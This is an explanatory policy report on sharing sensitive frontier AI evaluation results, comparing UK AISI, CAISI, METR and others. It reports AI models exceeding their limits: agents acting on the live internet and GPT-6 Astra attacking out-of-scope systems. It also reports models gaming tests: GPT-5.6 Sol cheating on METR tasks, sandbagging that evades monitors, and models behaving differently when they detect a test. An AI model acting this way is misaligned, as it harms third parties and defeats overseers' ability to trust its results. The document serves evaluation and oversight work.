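# Who should receive sensitive results from frontier AI evaluations

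## What does an evaluation result contain, and which parts are sensitive?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nobody can predict such a model's exact abilities from its training, so developers and outside bodies test it, before and after release, for abilities that could help cause grave harm, such as the ability to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The field calls these tests evaluations. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, defines them as structured tests of a model's capabilities in a given domain.

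Evaluation findings can warn the people who have to prepare for an attack, but some findings would also help the attacker. Who should receive them depends a good deal on which part is being shared, because a single test yields anything from a one-line verdict to thousands of pages of records.

### What the tests measure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test what it is inclined to do, such as whether it resists being shut down. Most later work relies on this distinction. A model might be able to write an attack but never do so unasked, while a moderately skilled model might do so often.

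In its first year, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's evaluator, described its methods for testing capability in a post titled *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated question sets are cheap and cover many topics. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a long task, such as finding a hidden file on a target computer. Domain experts also probe the model by hand, and in "uplift" studies some people attempt a task with the model's help while others use ordinary tools such as internet search. Other tests examine behaviour rather than capability. In September 2026, UK AISI published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

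Safeguards need separate tests, in which the tester acts as an attacker and tries to get past the refusals and filters that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. Capability testers want these safeguards switched off, because a refusal looks much like an inability in the scores. UK AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version of the model as well as the version they plan to release.

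### The layers of a result

Disclosing an evaluation result can help someone cause harm, make a test worthless by revealing its questions, expose a developer's trade secrets, or show rivals how good its next model is before release. Developers also fear embarrassment and lawsuits, and participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that, without some legal protection, those who find a risk have strong reasons to suppress it. That fear probably explains many decisions not to disclose, but it is a poor reason to withhold a finding from a body whose job is to act on it.

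The outermost layer of an evaluation result is the verdict on whether the model has crossed a threshold. Several developers publish safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and attach safeguards to them, so the verdict affects which safeguards a developer applies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cyber capability. This means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A bank or a ministry can act on that verdict without technical skill, but cannot check it. A verdict gives an attacker no instructions, but it is not quite harmless. Shevlane and colleagues repeat an old remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. They worry that proof of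 a new offensive ability could draw investment into weapons programmes.

An evaluation result also contains a score, with its uncertainty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and got through 22 steps on average. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the first result and from about 26% to 88% for the second, so these two figures alone would not establish that the model had improved. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and this is better evidence of improvement. Anyone with the scores and the number of attempts, including a competitor, can calculate these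 intervals and follow the trend from one model to the next. When the testing company Irregular published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, rivals learned that the model had solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave them a fairly exact measure of the improvement. Attackers can also use scores to decide which model is worth trying to break. For biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* advises against drawing attention to models that readily produce harmful information and have inadequate safeguards.

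A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the simulated network attack, but only on a network with no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Low scores can also mislead, because the model may have refused the questions or deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for public reports on chemical and biological tests, which include stating the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and the techniques testers used to draw out the model's abilities.

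Those techniques, known as elicitation, include clever prompts, extra training and software that lets the model use tools or work in many steps. They are sensitive because a bad actor could apply them to similar models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share even where the tests themselves are not. The methods may also be trade secrets. Experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted disagreed about publishing them, though many were in favour. One compromise in its brief is to publish the number of hours testers spent on elicitation, which gives readers some idea of how hard they tried but is almost no help to an attacker.

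A result may also include the test items, which are the questions and tasks themselves. A biologist who sees a few of them can judge how relevant the test is to making a weapon. But items that reach the internet may end up in the next model's training data, and its high scores will then mean very little. Shevlane and colleagues also expect that some developers might deliberately train on them to pass an outside audit, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Worse, someone who wants a model to be good at the dangerous task could train it on the items. Items can be disclosed in part. In a specimen question about enhancing a pathogen, McCaslin and colleagues black out the organism, the trait and the laboratory steps, but leave the structure of the task and its difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

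Evaluators also keep records of the runs, which can include every prompt, answer and action and sometimes the model's written reasoning. These records can reveal problems that no score was designed to capture. For example, in August 2026 UK AISI reported on a cyber test that it had run 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent (a model acting on its own through software tools) had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The same records are hard to share. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed transcripts might reveal specific pathogens, methods of building software around the model, or weak points in its safeguards. Redaction is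 of limited help because it would often remove the passage that shows why a model succeeded.

The most dangerous layer of a result contains the details of a working attack, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or code that exploits a flaw in widely used software. The developer or the software's maintainer needs these details to repair the fault, but anyone else who gets them can use them immediately. For vulnerabilities in a model, the Frontier Model Forum would limit such details to parties with a decision to make, and allow wider sharing after a repair or a set period, such as twelve months. This layer can therefore become safe to share quite quickly, except when it contains something that can't be patched, such as a method for enhancing a pathogen.

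The order of these layers is only a rough guide to sensitivity, which also depends on what the test found. For example, the name of the tested model is routine information unless the test finds a weakness in the model's safeguards. Some experts in the Frontier Model Forum's discussions wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a capability, since outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to be hazardous. That seems right, but it has a side effect that the Forum does not discuss. If developers publish everything about harmless models and little about dangerous ones, readers can take a thin report as evidence that a model is dangerous.

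When readers need assurance but not the sensitive material itself, a third party can sometimes review it for them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report. Developers can also give assurance to evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once confirmed to METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The value of such a statement depends on who makes it and what they were able to see.

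### Could shared results speed up a race?

Besides misuse, Shevlane and colleagues raise a concern about sharing results between competing developers. Test results from before release could alert rivals to a coming product, and the rivals might then hurry their own release and spend less time on safety. Models that score high on dangerous tasks also tend to be more capable in general, so a developer that sees a competitor's results may realise it has fallen behind and may cut corners on safety to catch up.

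Their solution is to share less about capabilities and more about alignment. Under the policy they sketch, developers would promptly tell one another about unexpected or important alignment problems, but would describe the training only at a high level unless a particular class of methods was causing the trouble. For dangerous capabilities, they would report only that a model had passed certain thresholds, set high so that the report reveals little, and would wait until deployment to share more.

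A coarse report is much better suited to rivals than to anyone who has to prepare for the model's release. Defenders who hear only that a model has passed a high threshold find out late and don't learn how fast it was approaching. A coarse report also still tips off rivals, because news that a competitor has passed a very high threshold is about the strongest spur they could receive. Developers don't always keep this information secret anyway. In August 2026, OpenAI publicly discussed Astra's cyber capability before releasing the model, and announced that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test it.

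Shevlane and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but don't measure how large the effect is. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) grants that transparency about companies' internal AI research could intensify a race, but judges the risk minimal because regulators and third parties would oversee safety practices better. This argument that the benefit outweighs the harm holds only if those recipients keep the information from competitors.

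### Receiving a result and receiving the model

A body that receives only a result depends on someone else's test. It may be able to tell from the method and the records that the testers gave up too early, or that the safeguards were on when they should have been off, but it cannot run the test again. A body with access to the model can rerun the test and ask questions that the developer never thought of. A government evaluator with access can also draw on secret knowledge about particular threats.

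Access to a model brings risks that a report does not. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to mount an attack. An outsider can work out parts of the model's design from technical outputs such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model and information about it separately, and grade the combinations from AL1 (questions and answers, with minimal information) to AL3 (the model's internals, with comprehensive information).

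Evaluators who get access also have secrets to protect. UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and it does not reveal its full method to them because a developer that knows the test can prepare for it. As of the same post, the institute was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. In an early case, METR and Redwood Research, another independent organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators worked on site but could not question the model involved.

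### Who could receive a result

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a disproportionate degree. They were to share more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body", a description that could fit many recipients (quoted in Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*).

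- Civilian testing institutes, such as UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026), test models themselves and advise their governments.
- Security agencies know which attackers are active and what they want, though some of these agencies also have an interest in using offensive capabilities.
- Regulators, such as the EU AI Office, need results in order to check whether a developer is keeping the law.
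- Allied governments face the same attackers as the developer's home government but usually have less hold over the developer.
- Independent evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, belong to neither a developer nor a government, and can check the claims of both.
- Defenders, among them cyber defence agencies, public health agencies and software maintainers, can reduce the harm that a finding points to.
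- Other developers may have the same fault in their own models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern under an agreement that, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, restricts the use of what they receive to safety and security.
- The public can hold all the others to account, but whatever reaches the public reaches attackers as well.

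Three tests help compare possible recipients. Expertise is the ability to run or read an evaluation well enough to notice when it is weak. Accountability concerns whom the recipient must answer to if it misuses a result or does nothing with it. Security is the ability to protect the material from thieves and from carelessness by the recipient's own staff. How strictly to apply each test depends on the layer of the result. For example, a hospital's IT department might fail all three as a recipient of full transcripts and still be the right place to send a warning.

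## How capable are government evaluators?

An evaluator's published tests show what it has done, not just what its budget would allow. UK AISI publishes much more than its American counterpart, so outsiders can judge its skill more fully. AISI's blog has about forty posts from February to October 2026. Some announce partnerships, but most describe tests, methods or free software for other testers.

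### UK AISI's test record

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on hidden-file tasks, known as capture-the-flag challenges, and on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, averaged over five runs. No model could manage that level before April 2025. The institute also builds cyber ranges because the challenges test skills one at a time, while a range requires a model to chain many steps together. Mythos Preview completed one range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute estimates that the same range would take a human expert about 20 hours.

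The institute cautioned that the result applied only to small, weakly defended networks, because the range had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed a second range, which imitates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about attacks on industry.

UK AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. This range, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional research company's network, with automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's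 hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design.

The prediction was wrong. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and that an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Chance is a much smaller concern than with Mythos Preview, because the lower bound of a 95% confidence interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is about 74%.

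These results still come with large caveats. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network also had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. The institute also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services from the start, when they should have had to break into the outer machines first. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they can get in.

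UK AISI disclosed that mistake itself, as it had the August incident in which agents left one of its tests and acted on the live internet. Both count against its skill at running tests. But outsiders would not see most errors of this kind unless the evaluator published them, so disclosure at least lets them judge the evaluator on its errors.

Its September test of GPT-6 Astra measured behaviour instead of ability, with the model's cyber filters off. Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on a simulated software supplier in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The testers then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally attacked others. They also noticed that Astra often asked for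 permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. This kind of testing needs people who read the records closely and change the test in response. The result's main weakness is that Astra may have behaved differently because it spotted signs of a simulation.

Some of the institute's most useful work for defenders concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Defenders can use this gap to estimate roughly when attackers will have an ability that evaluators have found in a closed model.

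The institute has help turning its results into advice. When it published the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote a companion post for British organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists his recommendations, which include fixing flaws within hours and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. Haigh also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. Few of his readers could have worked out both the recommendations and the warning from the scores.

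### CAISI's test record

The US centre has a thinner public record, but parts of it are impressive. In July 2025, a CAISI team examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team first thought that attackers could not use the flaws because other protections blocked them. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for misleading the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. This took expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI agents. The account comes from OpenAI, which has reasons to be polite about a government partner but had no obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product.

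By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models with reduced safeguards. In July, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading closed US models in cyber abilities. As early as 2024, the two bodies had jointly tested models before their release, including OpenAI's o1.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) is less flattering to CAISI. It notes that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI may have tested for other things or shared its findings in confidence. CAISI has also published little that would indicate its abilities since June, when the Trump administration stopped it from releasing its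 assessments. The evidence suggests that CAISI had strong testers in 2025, but outsiders now have little way to tell whether it still does.

### What US security agencies add

CAISI can draw on other parts of the US government through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group set up in 2024. Its members include the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, which hold information that most civilian testers never see.

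Government evaluators have their clearest advantage in testing what models know about weapons. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories work with classified information on nuclear weapons, so they can tell whether a model's answer is correct and whether it goes beyond what is already public. A civilian tester may be unable to do either, and might not know which questions to ask.

The agencies' knowledge of active attackers, or threat intelligence, also helps them judge how dangerous a model is. Suppose a group lacks only one technical step needed for an attack. A model that helps with that step is dangerous even if its average score is low, but only someone who knows about the group can recognize the danger. UK AISI similarly wrote in 2024 that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them.

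However, knowing about weapons is a different skill from testing models, and a weapons scientist may have little practice in eliciting a model's abilities. Some agencies do have experience with testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to assess its models for nuclear risks. But agencies keep most such work secret, so nobody can judge from public evidence how well they test models. It is safest to assume only that they are excellent at interpreting certain results.

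### The EU AI Office and other national institutes

The EU AI Office has legal powers over developers that UK AISI and CAISI lack, but its technical strength is harder to measure. The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024. That figure includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technologists, and the office's duties go well beyond dangerous capabilities. The number who could test a frontier model must be much smaller, so the total is not comparable to the size of UK AISI's technical team.

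The office also buys in expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, in areas such as weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Using contractors is sensible, and UK AISI also did so when it brought in SpecterOps for Zero Energy. But UK AISI has a large team of its own that can specify the work and notice when a contractor has done it badly. An office with fewer specialists has to trust its contractors more, and may find it hard to challenge a developer who disputes the contractors' findings.

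Other countries have institutes too, and they do much of their testing together. Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with UK AISI, and Germany issued a joint statement with Britain the following month. An international network of these institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice. Members had earlier run a joint exercise on testing agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. This cooperation spreads methods and probably helps smaller institutes understand other people's results, but it doesn't show that they could run a full set of tests on an unreleased model by themselves.

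### Money and computing power

As of June 2026, UK AISI gave its budget as £66 million per financial year. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the British government granted it £240 million in 2025. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced an additional £120 million in October 2026, nearly two years' funding at the June rate.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. In July, Transformer had put UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, because it also counted the first half of a two-year, $10 million loan to CAISI from a government technology fund. The basic $10 million had not changed in three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although the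 models had become far more capable and harder to test.

Lack of money is the simplest problem to fix. A House bill would double CAISI's funding to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. According to Transformer, he did so because a House rule stops bills from exceeding a ceiling, which was $20 million at the time. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that an increase to $20 million would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, a little better.

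Computing power is a smaller obstacle than one might expect, though it does affect the results. UK AISI warned in a July 2026 briefing, summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), that low-budget tests can underestimate a model. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure use.

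But the runs themselves can be inexpensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security. At those prices, all 23 successful runs would cost about $7,000, which CAISSI could easily afford. Five months of skilled work on the range must have cost far more. Testing many models on many tasks costs more, but staff are still likely to be the main expense.

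UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing equipment. This helps with research and with testing open-weight models, but less with testing closed models, because developers rarely let those leave their own or their cloud providers' machines.

### Staff and pay

UK AISI's technical team grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by June 2026. Transformer estimates that the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff overall. Staff size matters because testing before a release has a deadline, and a small team that spends weeks on one model has nobody free to test the next. In 2024, UK AISI planned one to two weeks for automated tests, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for the deepest tests, which involve outside experts and human trials.

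Hiring technical staff is difficult for any government because they can earn much more at an AI company. Britain has dealt with this partly by paying above its normal civil service scales. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. At the top level, the ordinary civil service salary is £74,605, and a "technical allowance" makes up the rest. This is still well below what leading AI companies pay, so the institute also advertises early access to models, freedom to publish and direct influence on government.

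Security clearance further limits who can be hired. The advertised job requires it, and applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. These requirements are a reasonable way to get staff who can handle secret information, but they exclude many foreign researchers in a field with few experts.

CAISI has attracted good people despite its budget. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical talent is widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as the centre's head of AI safety. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre should recruit experts for limited "tours of duty". That could suit people who don't want to leave industry permanently. It would also mean constant turnover, and testers who expect to return to a developer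 may be reluctant to offend one.

A larger budget would help with pay, but it wouldn't immediately produce experienced testers, and Britain's latest plans may make them scarcer. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the October budget also provided £40 million for a unit to investigate rogue AI agents and £165 million for a biosecurity initiative. Both could be useful partners for UK AISI, but they will want to hire some of the same specialists.

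### Access to unreleased models

Access depends mainly on developers' consent. UK AISI tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and agreed new partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the details from its website that month without explanation.

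On paper, the US centre's access was about as broad as UK AISI's, on a fraction of the budget. A bigger budget would not stop a developer from withdrawing either body's access, as happened when UK AISI lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Preventing that would require a binding contract or a law.

The depth of access matters as well as the number of companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and that it was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning. OpenAI saw this mostly when it had told the model to evade its monitors, so it isn't evidence that Astra cheats on ordinary tests. But an outside evaluator who sees only the model's answers, or even its written reasoning as well, can now be less confident that a low score means low ability. More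 staff would help little if the developer gave them no deeper access.

### Leadership

CAISI's most serious recent problem is leadership turnover. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and appointed Arvind Raman, who also runs the centre's parent institute, as acting director.

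In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A month later, two former officials told AP that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Supporters argue that this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also take experienced people away from testing, and a small team can't easily spare them.

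An evaluator's technical skill is of limited use if its findings don't influence decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026, but that its findings had little influence on the decision. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has regulatory powers, but UK AISI is better connected within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ.

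UK AISI has also had some instability. Beaumont became interim director in September 2025, and in July 2026 a new government abolished the institute's parent department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, or about three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. The institute still went on to publish its tests of GPT-6 Astra, and by December it had a chief executive, Henry de Zoete. An institute can evidently survive an interim director and a reorganisation when its funding and political support hold.

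CAISI has lacked adequate funding and, for much of 2026, adequate support. The House bill that would raise its budget would also write it into law, making it harder for an administration to dissolve the centre or leave it without a clear job. That might also reassure people who hesitate to join. But the White House could still dismiss the centre's director unless Congress restricted that power too.

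## How capable are independent evaluators, and how do the two groups compare?

UK AISI tests for a wide range of risks, from network attacks to a model's tendency to break rules. Most evaluators outside government concentrate on one kind of risk, so their skill is best judged separately for each kind.

### Who the evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how well models handle long tasks on their own, and whether their developers could lose control of them. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about seven times what CAISI gets in a year, though the commitments may cover several years. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models.

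METR's access has varied by project. When it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR could also read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review.

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which it defines in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. In 2024 it showed that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI to measure how well OpenAI's training methods reduced scheming.

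Irregular, which ran the 226 hacking challenges on GPT-6 Astra, specialises in cyber ability. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit. Redwood Research works mainly on ways to use models safely even if they can't be trusted. Some newer evaluators have closer commercial ties to developers. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay directly for assessments by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

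Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named a university group among its evaluators in autumn 2026. But academics can still develop demanding test methods without a developer's permission, because anyone can study the internals of an open-weight model.

### How much evaluators can see

Charnock and colleagues based their three access levels on the access developers had already granted, existing proposals and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the one before.

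| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Questions and answers, written reasoning, a version trained without refusals, filters on or off | Extra training on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each possible next word, the filters' responses | The model's internal states and training signals, direct access to the filters |
| Information | An outline of the training data, the model's standing instructions, the developer's statements about its own results, details of the safeguards | A detailed account of how the developer ran its tests, and the settings in use | Full internal reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data |
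| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Some real tests have fallen short of even AL1. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

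Limited access can make an evaluator miss a capability in several ways, even with the safeguards off. An evaluator who can only ask questions sees only the answers the model happens to give. Suppose a model produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, while a determined attacker can keep asking. With AL2 access, the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, even if the model never gives that answer during the test.

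A little extra training on relevant examples can reveal a dangerous ability that a model has learned not to show. An evaluator who can't do this training may conclude that the ability is absent. This matters most when users will be able to retrain the model themselves, as they can with an open-weight model.

Evaluators need time because tests often break. With three weeks or less, they usually can't build a test for a particular model, or repair and rerun one that failed. Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one kind of access can make up for the lack of another. Long documentation of the training data is little use to an evaluator with five days to read it, and it won't reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) if the evaluator can't look inside the model.

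They think developers could offer AL2 now without much security risk. The case for AL3 is less certain. When they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried AL3 on a closed model, so the evidence for its value came from open-weight models.

### Three estimates from one test

METR's best-known measure is the "50% time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then calculates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

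METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June through an online connection, with access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. This is close to the model access in AL1. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, it hid code in its draft submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

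METR got three very different estimates from the same runs, depending on how it treated the cheating:

- 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure. This is METR's usual method, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so the estimate may be too low. It may also be too high if METR failed to detect some of the cheating.
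- More than 270 hours, if cheating counts as success. This gives Sol credit for work that it avoided doing. It is also far beyond the length of the tasks, so it depends on extending a curve well past the data.
- 71 hours, if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating. This seems the fairest method, but it left no data at all for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

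METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it was only partly independent of OpenAI, because METR based it on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

An official who received only the first estimate, 11.3 hours, might reasonably conclude that Sol was unremarkable, since Transformer notes that this figure puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. To see the problem, the official would need to ask how METR had scored cheating, which tasks remained after the exclusions, and how long the longest ones were. People who have run such tests know to ask these questions. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that interpreting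 a result accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed.

METR's comments on Sol's behaviour are even easier to misread. METR found Sol's cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour and so would probably notice worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A recipient with no experience of testing would probably see the decrease simply as good news.

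### When a model recognises a test

A test of behaviour is informative only if the model would act the same way elsewhere. METR noticed that Sol often reasoned about its situation and the test environment. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception, might have been responding to signs of a test. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its joint work with OpenAI has demonstrated that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

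When a model recognizes a test, the result can be wrong in either direction. The model may behave better than it would in use if it detects a test of honesty, but it may attack more freely if it detects that a network is simulated, because nobody would be hurt. This makes it hard to adjust the score, even when the evaluator knows that the model noticed the test.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic and read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Reading the reasoning works less well on a model such as Astra, which has some control over what it writes there. Access to internal states might help detect deliberate underperformance, which is one of the better arguments for AL3. Another option is to study what models do in training and in a developer's daily work, where much of the activity isn't a safety test.

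### The Hugging Face investigation

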